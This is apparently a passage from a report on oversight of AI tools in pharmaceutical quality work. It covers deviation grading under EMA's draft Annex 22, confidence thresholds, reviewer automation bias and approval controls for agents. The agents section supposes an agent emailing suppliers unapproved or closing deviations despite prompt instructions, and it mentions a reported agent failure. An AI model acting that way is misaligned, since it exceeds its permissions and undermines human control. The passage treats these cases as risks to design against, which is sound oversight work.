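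In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June give early 2027. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 for delivering a final text to the European Commission, in parallel with the revised Annex 11. That fits publication in early 2027 if the Commission publishes the text a few months after receiving it. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The exclusion is therefore still only a proposal, and EMA may soften it.

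### Decisions that guardrails may not cover

EMA asked the experts whether, for some classes of critical decisions, "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". It also asked whether the effort could become so disproportionate that firms should not use generative AI for certain critical functions.

Where the law requires certification by a Qualified Person or approval by the quality unit, no guardrail can replace them. Judgements that feed into those decisions are harder cases. A plant can rely on a guardrail for these judgements only as far as it has evidence that the guardrail works, and it can collect that evidence only for errors it can recognise. For example, it can insert invented log entries into 500 generated narratives and count how many the software blocks. It can run the same test with wrong equipment numbers or with serious deviations graded as minor.

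Omissions are much harder to test for. In the cracked-vial case, a generated investigation might attribute the cracks to a new lot of glass and leave out the refitted guide rail. Every statement in it could still be true and every reference real. To count such failures, the plant would need many past deviations with a known cause, and it may have few. A root-cause conclusion that closes a deviation on a sterile product is therefore a strong candidate for the class that EMA asked about.

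Human investigators also reach wrong conclusions, and plants rarely know how often. But investigators can inspect the equipment, while a text model working from the file cannot. If the technician never logged that the guide rail was refitted, no check on the generated text will reveal it, but an engineer may find it by measuring the rail. A firm can use generative AI to propose causes for the engineer to test, though the present draft would exclude even this use if the investigation counts as critical.

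## Where in the workflow a person can intervene

An engineer who measures the guide rail is checking one proposed cause in one investigation. People can also intervene before a tool goes into use, when its confidence is low, or after many of its outputs have taken effect, and they see different errors at each point.

| Where a person intervenes | Errors they can catch | Errors they are likely to miss |
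|---|---|---|
| Approving the intended use and acceptance criteria | Unsuitable tasks, and tests that a bad model would pass | Individual wrong outputs, and inputs nobody foresaw |
| Judging every output | Errors visible in the file | Patterns across files, and records the tool failed to find |
| Judging only uncertain cases | Errors with low confidence scores | Confident errors |
| Sampling the rest | Frequent errors, including confident ones | Most rare errors |
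| Reviewing trends | Repeated errors at one site or on one product | One-off errors, and errors spread evenly everywhere |
| Stopping the system | None alone, but it prevents repetition | Errors that have already taken effect |

### Approval before use

PIC/S's draft Annex 22 makes a process expert responsible for the description of the intended use and for the acceptance criteria. The firm must approve both before acceptance testing begins. One decision at this stage can prevent a whole class of errors. For example, if a grading tool was trained only on reports from the sterile filling hall, an expert who restricts it to that hall prevents the errors it would have made elsewhere.

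The expert can also reject a misleading test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test deviations are high-risk, and the plan requires 95% accuracy. A model that labelled every report "minor" would pass. A better test sets a minimum share of high-risk deviations that the model must recognise. If it recognises 45 of the 50, the measured rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. Whoever approves that result accepts that the model may under-grade between a tenth and about a fifth of high-risk deviations, and has to decide who will catch them later.

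### Judging every output

A reviewer who reads each file can catch errors that are visible in it, such as a "minor" grade where the operator describes a cracked sterile vial. If a firm has tested an advisory model less thoroughly, clause 10.5 of the draft may require a person to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much the model has been tested. Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, considers it harder to show that a person reviews consistently than to test software, because most teams have far less practice at it.

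In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2025) objected that the clause was too prescriptive and might discourage firms from using machine learning. It suggested that automated monitoring could alert experts to anomalies at preset thresholds, so that they review outputs only when necessary. Under the clause, full review "may" be needed, which is less strict than the objection implies. ISPE has a good point about reviewers' time, but its alternative catches only errors that the monitoring software detects as unusual. A serious deviation that reads like hundreds of minor ones would not trigger an alert.

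### Confidence thresholds and the "undecided" outcome

A confidence threshold is the score below which a system withholds its answer or passes the case to a person. Under clause 9.2 of the draft, firms should set an appropriate threshold and consider an "undecided" outcome when the score is very low. On the vial line, the machine could divert an undecided vial to manual inspection. An undecided deviation should wait until a specialist grades it. If the software instead enters "minor" after 48 hours, it is still making the decision autonomously.

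The threshold works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is correct. To check this, a plant can group past deviations by score and compare each group's average score with its share of correct grades. ISPE recommends the Brier score as one measure. It is the average squared gap between the model's score and the outcome (1 for a correct grade, 0 for a wrong one). A grade with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if correct and 0.81 if wrong, so confident errors add heavily to the total.

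A well-calibrated model still makes confident errors. Of 600 labels it scores at 0.99, about 6 will be wrong, and if only labels scoring below 0.90 go to a person, none of those 6 will be reviewed. A plant can set a higher threshold for "minor" than for "critical", because a wrong "critical" usually leads only to an unnecessary investigation. Poor calibration makes the problem worse. A classifier that must divide its score among three known grades cannot indicate that a report is unlike anything in its training data, and may give one grade a high score anyway.

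Asking a language model to rate its own confidence is a weak substitute. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tested this at the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb on cancer records, not GMP files. The model had to decide whether each change in a patient's treatment began a new line of therapy. Clinicians had already judged all 136 treatment histories, so the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing which to review. They measured what share of the group clinicians would have to review to leave only 5% of patients with an uncorrected error.

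| How the simulation chose patients for review | Share reviewed to reach 5% residual error |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest self-reported confidence first | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on clinicians' past corrections first | 44.6% |
| Only patients known to have errors | 29.8% |

The third method groups similar decisions and estimates how often clinicians overturn the model's answer in each group. The estimate is (*e* + 4*p*) / (*n* + 4), where *n* is the number of answers they have reviewed, *e* is the number they overturned and *p* is a starting estimate. A plant could apply this to deviations. If specialists have reviewed 12 "minor" grades for glass defects and overturned 3, and the starting estimate was 20%, the new estimate is (3 + 0.8) / 16, or about 24%. Confidence in the next such grade should therefore be about 76%, even if the model's output gives 95%.

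This works because errors cluster. In the cancer records, repeated drug regimens made up 6% of the transitions but 23% of the errors. Errors in deviation grades may cluster similarly, but a plant would have to check that on its own files. It would also have to review some files from the high-confidence groups to learn whether that confidence is justified.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a medicines plant. First, the simulation assumed that review corrected every error among the patients reviewed. Reaching a 5% error rate required reviewing about 30% of patients even when they were chosen perfectly, so a reviewer who corrected only 60% of the errors could have read every history without reaching that rate. Second, the researchers fed clinicians' decisions back into the model's instructions after each round. Doing this in a plant would repeatedly change the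 system during use, but the confidence calculation can run separately from a frozen model.

A model that answers "Cannot determine" may give a different answer when it receives the same request again. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, repeatedly sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments of language models. Each request asked whether a device maker's documents met a requirement, and the possible labels were "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". Twelve deployments gave different labels for at least one repeated request. In one case, five identical requests on the same day produced one "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied" and three "Cannot determine". A plant that ran this request once could have received "Satisfied" and never sent the case to a person.

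Suzuki's company built a reproducible alternative, and the experiment did not measure which labels were correct. Still, the plant could run each request several times and send any that receive different labels to a specialist.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative. A plant records 1,000 deviations, of which 50 are high-risk. The model labels 800 deviations "minor", including 5 of the high-risk ones. Of these 800 labels, 120 have low confidence scores, including 3 of the 5 errors. A specialist who reads a mislabelled case has an assumed 0.6 probability of catching the error. Each case takes 15 minutes to read.

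The plant concentrates on the minor labels because a deviation labelled "minor" may not be investigated further. In Pharmaceutical Online's *How Amgen Uses AI Tools To Improve Manufacturing Deviation Investigations*, DiMartino explains that the drug maker Amgen ranks its deviations by risk and tracks the low-risk ones without necessarily investigating them. By contrast, if a deviation is wrongly labelled "critical", investigators will read the file and probably notice the error.

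The expected number of missed errors is 5 minus the detection probability times the number of errors in the files that specialists read. If they read every minor label, they encounter all 5 errors and catch 3 on average, so 2 remain. If they read only the low-confidence labels, they encounter 3 errors and catch 1.8, so 3.2 remain. A 10% random sample contains half an error on average, of which they catch 0.3, so 4.7 remain. The table also shows results for a worse and a better reviewer.

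| What specialists read | Files | Hours | Misses if detection is 0.3 | Misses at 0.6 | Misses at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every minor label | 800 | 200 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Low-confidence minor labels | 120 | 30 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| A 10% random sample of minor labels | 80 | 20 | 4.85 | 4.7 | 4.55 |
| Low-confidence labels and 10% of the other 680 | 188 | 47 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

Reviewing only the low-confidence labels takes 15% of the time of full review and catches 60% as many errors. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 2 errors, because the model gave those labels high confidence and nobody reads them. Full review has no such limit, so its result depends much more on the reviewer. Training that raised the detection rate from 0.6 to 0.9 would catch 1.5 more errors under full review and 0.9 more under low-confidence review.

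Detection also depends on workload. At forty deviations a day, the 800 files arrive over 25 working days, so reading them all would take one specialist eight hours a day. A specialist with other duties will hurry. If hurrying lowered the detection probability from 0.6 to below 0.36, full review would miss more errors than careful reading of the 120 low-confidence files.

The example also shows how high the threshold has to be when serious errors are rare. Of the 120 low-confidence labels, 117 are correct in that the deviation is not high-risk. A well-calibrated model would therefore give them an average score of about 0.975, and the threshold would have to be above that. A plant that followed clause 9.2's wording and flagged only "very low" scores would probably miss most of these errors.

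### Sampling the rest

Random sampling catches few errors, but it lets the plant estimate how many there are, including those made with high confidence. One sample of 80 files is too small for a reliable estimate. If five serious deviations in every 1,000 are misgraded and specialists have a 0.6 probability of detecting each error they review, there is a 73% chance that they will find none of the five and the manager will receive a clean report.

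In a year with 10,000 deviations, the model would make about 50 such errors, and the specialists sampling its labels would find about 3. To estimate the total, the plant divides 3 by the 10% sampling rate and then by the 60% detection rate, which gives 50. If it assumed that the specialists caught every error in the sample, it would estimate only 30. Having two specialists grade each sampled file independently would raise the detection rate and add little work, since the sample is small.

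### Reviewing trends

Some errors look reasonable in each file. In Bhandari's account, his client discovered the misgraded packaging site only by comparing sites. How soon such a comparison reveals a problem depends on the number of reports. If 5% of deviations are high-risk at the other sites, a site with 20 deviations has a 36% chance of having none by luck. With 100 deviations the chance is 0.6%, and a run of low and medium grades needs an explanation. A small site may take a year to record 100 deviations, and by then its batches have shipped.

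If the model under-grades the same kind of deviation at every site, comparing sites will not reveal the error. The plant can instead compare the grades with those from before it introduced the tool, or with evidence that does not pass through the model, such as complaints about cracked vials. Trend review is also the main check on cases that nobody investigates individually, such as Amgen's low-risk deviations.

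### Stopping the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Most quality management tools are probably not high-risk under the Act, but the idea of a safe state is still useful. When an inspection machine stops, the line stops or the vials go to manual inspection. The safe state is less obvious for a grading tool. Open files should return to a specialist's queue, affected batches should stay on hold, and someone should reopen recent closures.

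The person on shift needs the authority to stop the tool without first proving that it is faulty. A rule agreed in advance makes this easier, such as suspending automatic closure whenever a sample of deviations closed by the tool includes a serious one. The plant also needs enough trained people to work without the tool. If it has cut staff because the tool handles most of the forty daily deviations, managers will hesitate to stop the tool when they should.

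### Agents

An AI agent handling the cracked-vial deviation with little or no prompting might search the equipment logs, choose which earlier cases are relevant, draft the narrative, open a CAPA and email the glass supplier. A person who reads only the final narrative does not see the records the agent passed over, and by then the email has been sent. Errors also accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten will be right in only about 82% of cases.

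Drapeau reasons that an agent that can take different paths through the same task on two runs would count as probabilistic under draft Annex 22, which would keep it out of critical applications. Few GMP examples of agents have been published, and the best documented is the failure at Purolea. AI use in regulated manufacturing is also limited more broadly. BioSpace's *Compliance concerns hinder rollout of AI in drug manufacturing* reports on a survey of more than 400 professionals by CRB, a company that designs biopharma plants. In that survey, 1% used AI in most or all regulated manufacturing applications and another 8% were scaling it for many.

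A plant can still apply the same points of intervention to an agent, but it has to assign them to individual steps. One possible arrangement for the cracked vials is:

| Step | Can the plant undo it? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs and closed deviations | Nothing to undo | Read approved sources without asking |
| Draft the narrative and the CAPA | Yes | Write to a drafts folder without asking |
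| Grade or close the deviation | Only until the vials ship | Propose; a specialist approves first |
| Email the glass supplier | No | Propose; a named person approves the exact text |
| Approve a procedure or release the batch | Release: no, once patients have used the vials | Nothing; the quality unit or Qualified Person acts |

A person has to approve any irreversible step before the agent takes it, and the approval has to apply to that exact action. If the agent rewrites an email after a person has approved it, the approval no longer counts. Romero-Obon and colleagues describe a suitable structure, in which a separate layer of software carries out decisions only after people have approved them and logs every action. The plant should keep the number of approvals low enough for people to consider each one, because a supervisor asked to approve every search would soon click "yes" without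 considering the request.

Account permissions restrict an agent more reliably than instructions in its prompt. An agent may close a deviation even if its prompt forbids this, but it cannot do so from an account without that right, as long as the access controls work. The agent should have its own account, so that the audit trail separates its actions from those of employees, and it should have no access to anyone's electronic signature.

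*AI in GMP*, an article by the consultancy EY, argues that regulators already accept autonomy in advanced process control, where software adjusts a process within validated limits without a person approving each change, and that the problem is autonomy nobody can trace. The comparison supports narrow permissions more than agents in general, because a process controller changes a few numerical settings, each with an upper and a lower limit. EY acknowledges that such controllers are also deterministic, unlike agents.

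EY's argument is stronger for agents that choose which past deviations matter to an investigation, because these agents shape the evidence that people later judge. EY recommends restricting them to defined sources and logging what they use. A log shows which records the agent opened but may not show why it ignored the others. In Suzuki's results, the passages that models cited as evidence also changed at least as often as their labels in every deployment. One model changed its label on 11 of the 70 requests but cited different passages on 23. An investigator who relies on one run may therefore see different evidence from a colleague who runs the same request again.

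No agent should approve its own work. FDA refused in 2008 to let the same equipment perform and check a production step, and the reason also applies to an agent that drafts a CAPA and then declares it adequate. A second agent reviewing the work helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each agent misses 20% of errors independently, 4% get past both, but if both miss the same errors, 20% still do.

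Models from different suppliers may share weaknesses. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four language models as reviewers of assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. All four had broadly similar abilities and problems, and the researchers concluded that people were still needed to refine the reviews. Newer models may do better, and the results may not apply to deviation files. A simpler automated check can be more independent than a second model. Suzuki's system, for example, uses a fixed rule to check that each quotation appears in the source document. Such a rule can block an invented quotation before a specialist sees the draft, but the specialist still has to decide whether the genuine quotations support the conclusion.

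## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

A specialist who checks an AI tool's quotations, grades or drafts protects patients only by noticing the wrong ones. Where a plant has tested an advisory model less than it otherwise would, clause 3.3 of the PIC/S draft of Annex 22 would have it monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance", and clause 10.5 would have it keep records of the reviews. Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes this as a trade in which the plant tests the model less but has to document and monitor the person.

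A plant has to know what errors a model makes to find out whether reviewers catch them, and it learns that mainly by testing the model. A specialist who approves everything is perfectly consistent, so "consistent performance" is a poor target by itself, and the plant has to count how many errors its reviewers catch.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control that firms need to evaluate directly, because it can fail through workload, missing information or an approval step in the wrong place. FDA told Purolea that a person must clear any output from an AI agent, but National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that the agency did not specify how much review is enough.

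### How well people do the job now

Clause 4.3 of the draft requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. To check this, a plant needs an error rate for its own staff, which Drapeau suspects few plants have.

Manual visual inspection is an exception, because the industry has measured inspectors for decades. In a method that Julius Knapp developed around 1980, inspectors examine the same set of containers many times, and the plant records how often they reject each one. Containers that they reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone", and a new inspection machine has to reject these containers at least as reliably as the inspectors do. An inspector can still miss a container in the reject zone up to 30% of the time.

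Deviation grading appears to have no equally established method, but a plant could borrow the idea. It could take 500 past deviations, have a panel agree on the right grade for each, and ask specialists to grade them from the original reports. The specialists must not see the tool's proposals. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) warns that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when all of them saw the same AI suggestion. The plant should also do this before the tool goes live, because specialists may grade differently after a year of approving proposals, and the plant will no longer be able to measure the old process.

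The plant should count serious deviations separately, as in the model's own acceptance test. Where the tool only advises, the plant should compare specialists working alone with specialists who see the tool's proposals.

### Months of plausible grades

At Bhandari's client, the quality team approved wrong grades from the packaging site for months before a comparison between sites exposed them. Reading each file carefully might not have prevented this, because the tool proposed content for the CAPA along with each grade. Suppose the packaging site reports that some cartons carried the wrong strength. Because the report doesn't contain the word "sterile", the tool proposes "medium", along with a sensible corrective action. The grade looks reasonable to the specialist, even though a patient could take a double dose. To object, the specialist would have to assess the risk independently, and nothing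 in the file prompts them to do that.

This is one consultant's account, without figures, so it can't show how common such failures are. It also doesn't show whether the same specialists would have graded the files correctly on their own.

### Experiments on people and AI working together

Controlled experiments can answer that last question because researchers know which outputs are wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is roughly the gap in standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

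The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In one of the pooled papers, people used the same interface and an AI system that was 73% accurate on each task. When they had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

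The relevant comparison for a plant depends on the decision. The law requires a person to approve a procedure or certify a batch, so the baseline for those decisions is that person working alone, and the pooled result is encouraging. The plant could let the machine accept vials by itself, and a reviewer who overrules a better machine may do harm.

Most of these experiments also scored overall accuracy, which doesn't quite match a plant's priorities. Suppose a tool grades 500 deviations and under-grades 4 serious ones, which makes it 99.2% accurate. Reviewers correct 2 of the 4 but also wrongly raise 10 minor deviations to "major". Accuracy falls to 97.6%, so by the measure in the meta-analysis the reviewers made things worse. But they also halved the number of missed serious deviations, and most quality managers would accept ten unnecessary investigations in exchange.

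### When the suggestion is wrong

The meta-analysis averages over right and wrong AI outputs. To learn about automation bias, researchers have to look at the wrong ones separately.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so they followed the wrong suggestion or made an error of their own more than half of the time.

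These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones and give no rate for unaided reading. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, included that baseline. Correct AI advice helped the participants greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI advice.

Beck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on a task closer to paperwork. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistake a language model had made on similar tables. They scored each person on seven figures, four of which were wrong.

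| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught | Similar error in a deviation file |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented value | 82% | An equipment number with two digits swapped |
| Real value from the wrong year or category | About 77% | A log entry from another batch |
| Value that breaks the task's definitions | 31% | A grade that misapplies the grading procedure |

Participants could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table in front of them. To catch the third, they had to apply rules, and most failed to, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A plant that tests its reviewers only with wrong equipment numbers would therefore overestimate how well they catch errors.

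Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to supply the right value whenever they rejected one. These participants let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). This trade-off is bad for a plant, because a missed serious deviation does far more harm than a needless query. Requiring a written justification for every changed grade probably has the same effect.

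Fewer experiments have involved people checking real output from a language model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 online participants difficult questions on which GPT-4 was 75% accurate, and told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved accuracy where the model was wrong but not overall. In a second study, participants researched the model's longer answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 is an old model, and the participants had no special knowledge, so the exact results will not hold for a specialist with a current tool. Still, the second study gives plants reason to doubt that reviewers will catch errors just because they can look up the answers.

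Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a language model did better than either the model alone or people alone. They concluded that the people probably succeeded because they already knew some answers that the model did not. If that is right, reviewers help more by knowing things the model doesn't than by scrutinising its text. An engineer who remembers that a technician refitted the guide rail can reject a well-written narrative that gives the glass as the cause.

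Clinicians have shown automation bias with language models too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a leading model showed significant bias in their diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more training strongly protected radiology residents against this bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the study had only about 20 residents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

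### From radiologists and online workers to quality specialists

None of these experiments tested quality specialists on deviation files, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results from them.

Specialists know their own plant, and an inspector may ask them to defend what they signed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that such expertise and accountability matter. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online workers with little stake in the answer. Among the nine, studies of experts on realistic tasks had much weaker evidence of bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias appears to vary with task, interface and accountability.

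Evidence from real clinics is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly indicated atrial fibrillation. Clinicians treating their own patients accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. The trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who did and did not have a chatbot's help and found no systematic difference. This is good evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's text, but it does not establish that they would have caught its errors.

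Two features of quality work probably make review harder than it was in the experiments. The first is that errors are rarer. Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, and Beck's participants in 4 of 7. In the illustrative plant with 1,000 deviations, only 5 of the 800 "minor" labels were wrong, so a specialist would read about 160 labels for each wrong one. After long runs of correct output, reviewers have good reason to trust the tool and will probably check less carefully.

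The effort of checking also affects whether reviewers catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can look again at the same image, but a specialist checking a root-cause narrative has to open equipment logs, maintenance records and earlier deviations, and might still not find the one record that matters.

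Quality specialists would probably be better than online workers at spotting a wrong batch number, but many of them would probably overlook a missing or misjudged cause. These are guesses, and a plant that can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors should do that rather than assume they are good or bad at it.

### Planted errors and feedback

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant known errors in their queue and count how many they find. The planted files must carry a hidden marker, and the software must remove these files before they can enter a batch record, because a false deviation in a real record would be a data integrity problem. Reviewers should know that the site does this but not which files it has altered.

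A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. A specialist who catches 18 of 20 has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. If the 20 errors cover four types and the specialist catches all five of one type, the true rate for that type could still be as low as 48%. Pooling results across a department gives a more precise estimate, but only for the department as a whole. Planting errors much more often than they really occur will also make reviewers more alert than usual and inflate the measured rate.

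It is less clear whether planted errors improve review. Beck and colleagues tested part of the idea by making the first three suggestions wrong for half of their participants. These participants caught no more of the later errors than those who first saw three correct suggestions, but nobody told them which suggestions had been wrong.

People may work better with an AI if they learn the right answer after each case. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in an earlier meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions with this feedback. With feedback, person and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when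 the AI also gave explanations (*g* was about 0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may therefore help people who can learn when to believe them, but mislead people who cannot. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

Specialists in quality work get little feedback. If one wrongly approves a "minor" rating, usually nobody investigates, and the specialist never hears about the mistake. Planting errors is a promising but untested way to provide feedback, because the company knows the right answer and can tell the specialist at once.

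### Workload and qualification

Limits on workload are sensible, but none of the experiments covered here establishes a specific limit. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias to be worse under cognitive load. In Beck's experiment, people who took longer over the whole task were somewhat more accurate after adjusting for other differences, but the raw correlation was close to zero. Participants also spent about the same time on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). A rule that every file must stay open for five minutes would therefore do very little to guarantee that reviewers catch errors. A plant could find its own limit by comparing how many deliberately inserted errors specialists catch on days with 10, 20 and 30 files.

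Drapeau would qualify reviewers separately for each system, version and task. The test would be whether, under realistic time pressure, they detect specific failures such as a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about cause, an altered fact, or output that exceeds the tool's intended use. Completing a course on AI would not count. A column in Cell & Gene (2026) makes a similar distinction for staff who take samples in sterile areas at medicines makers, arguing that watching someone perform the sampling and passing them is not the same as measuring their competence.

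No one appears to have tested whether this kind of qualification reduces missed errors. The experiments partly support the reasoning behind it, because detection varied greatly with the type of error and the reader's experience, so a pass on one task is poor evidence about another. The workload may be the bigger obstacle. A plant with 10 reviewers, three tools and a new version of each tool every quarter would need 120 qualifications a year. At 20 planted errors each, someone would have to prepare and track 2,400 altered files. It would be more practical to repeat the whole test for a new tool or use and, after a version change, to test only the errors that the new version makes more often or in a new form.

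| Remedy | What researchers have tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Three wrong suggestions at the start, without feedback (Beck and colleagues) | No effect on later detection |
| Feedback after each case | Comparison between studies (Berger and colleagues) | Tentatively better, not shown to be the cause |
| Less effort to disagree | Randomised experiment (Beck and colleagues) | More errors caught, more correct outputs rejected |
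| Arguments for both answers | Randomised experiment (Recchia and colleagues) | Better when the model is wrong, no overall gain |
| Explanations or confidence scores | Pooled experiments (Vaccaro and colleagues) | No significant effect on average |
| Bonus pay for accuracy | Randomised experiment (Beck and colleagues) | No meaningful effect |
| Fixed limit on files per day | Only links between load, time and error | No established limit |
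| Qualification by system, version and use | Not tested | Unknown |

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends several measures for pathology, including documented confirmation of each AI recommendation, interfaces that make disagreement easy, and audits that look for patterns of error. The experiments above are relevant only to ease of disagreement. Documented confirmation proves that someone clicked, so on its own it would not have helped Bhandari's client, whose team had approved every grade. An audit for patterns of error eventually helped the client.

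### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The remaining remedy is to have the specialist grade the deviation before seeing the tool's grade. If the two grades differ, a second specialist decides. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has a well-documented record of outperforming either alone. That evidence doesn't come from a plant workflow, but the reason the combination works applies there too, and it is also the best answer to the discouraging results above.

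No check is perfect, but a second imperfect check still helps if it fails on different cases. The rate of uncaught errors is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that the reviewer accepts. Suppose a model under-grades 10 of 100 serious deviations, and a specialist working alone under-grades 6 of the same 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will under-grade the same deviation in only 0.6 cases on average. When only one of them errs, their grades differ, and a second specialist can correct the error.

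But plants often wrongly apply the 6% figure to a reviewer who has already seen the model's grade. Wrong suggestions drastically cut the radiologists' accuracy, so a specialist who is 94% reliable when working alone might accept half of the model's wrong grades. Then 5 serious deviations would get through, about eight times the calculated number.

Even when the specialist judges first, the errors are not fully independent, because a badly written report can mislead the specialist and the model in the same way. If half of the specialist's 6 misses are deviations that the model also misses, 3 get past both. That is more than the 0.6 expected if the errors were independent, but fewer than the 5 that get through when the specialist sees the model's grade first, or the 10 that the model would miss without any review.

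The reply is therefore right that a reviewer who catches half of the model's errors is well worth having, provided that they do not introduce worse ones. But it fails when a plant uses review to justify testing the model less, as clauses 3.3 and 10.5 allow. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which the errors left after people corrected pre-filled answers were more systematic than the errors of people who worked unaided. Systematic errors tend to affect the same site or product repeatedly, and a second reviewer who sees the same proposal is likely to miss them too.

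A specialist who judges a file before seeing the tool's proposal does the whole job, so the tool saves no time on that file. A plant could reserve this method for deviations on sterile products and a random sample of other deviations. Where it already pays two reviewers to check a file, it can get much of the benefit at almost no extra cost by hiding the tool's proposal from one of them.

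## Documents, change control and monitoring over the system's life

A single setting in the quality management software hides the tool's proposal from one of two reviewers. Other settings apply a confidence threshold, restrict the tool to one filling hall, or stop a grade from taking effect until a specialist selects it. An administrator or a supplier's update can easily reverse any of them. The settings maintain the boundary between decision support and autonomous decisions only while the firm knows what each should be, controls who may change it, and checks that it still works.

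### The documents that fix the boundary

A firm needs eight kinds of record for this, although it can combine several of them in one file.

| Document | What it must state |
|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses | Each use, its task in GMP work, its owner, and whether outputs take effect without a person |
| Intended-use statement | Task, inputs, users, limits and prohibited uses |
| Risk assessment | The ratings for consequence and model influence, with the evidence for each |
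| Assignment of decision rights | Who may decide, overrule the tool, suspend it and approve changes to it |
| Test plan and report | Metrics, acceptance criteria and test data, then the results and any departure from the plan |
| Review procedure | What the reviewer must open, which errors to look for, and what happens when reviewer and tool disagree |
| Training records | Which reviewer has qualified on which tool, version and task |
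| Log | Input, output, model version, reviewer and final decision for every case |

Clause 4.3 of the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the version in force, already calls for an up-to-date inventory of all relevant systems and their GMP functions. For critical systems, it also calls for a description of data flows and interfaces with other systems. AI tends to be left off such an inventory because it often arrives as a new feature in software that the firm listed years ago. A separate line for each use therefore works better than one line per product. The model that retrieves similar deviations, proposes grades and closes minor cases would then have three lines, and only the third would be marked "takes effect without a person".

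Annex 11 distinguishes a process owner, who is responsible for the business process, from a system owner, who is responsible for the software's availability, maintenance and data security. Neither should be able to lower the classifier's confidence threshold without approval from quality assurance, because the process owner benefits from faster closures and the system owner may not know what the threshold protects. Arnold & Porter list authority over model changes among the questions a plant may face at an inspection.

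Under Annex 11, systems that manage data and documents should record who entered, changed, confirmed or deleted data, and when. Such a log would show that a specialist confirmed "minor" at 14:05, but not what the model proposed or which version proposed it. Suppose a faulty version ran for five working days at a plant with forty deviations a day. If the log includes the version, the plant can pull those 200 files and regrade them. Without it, the plant can't tell which files were affected. The log should also store the report text given to the model, because someone may later correct the report. If the specialist entered a grade before seeing the proposal, the log should store that too.

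### A sample intended-use statement

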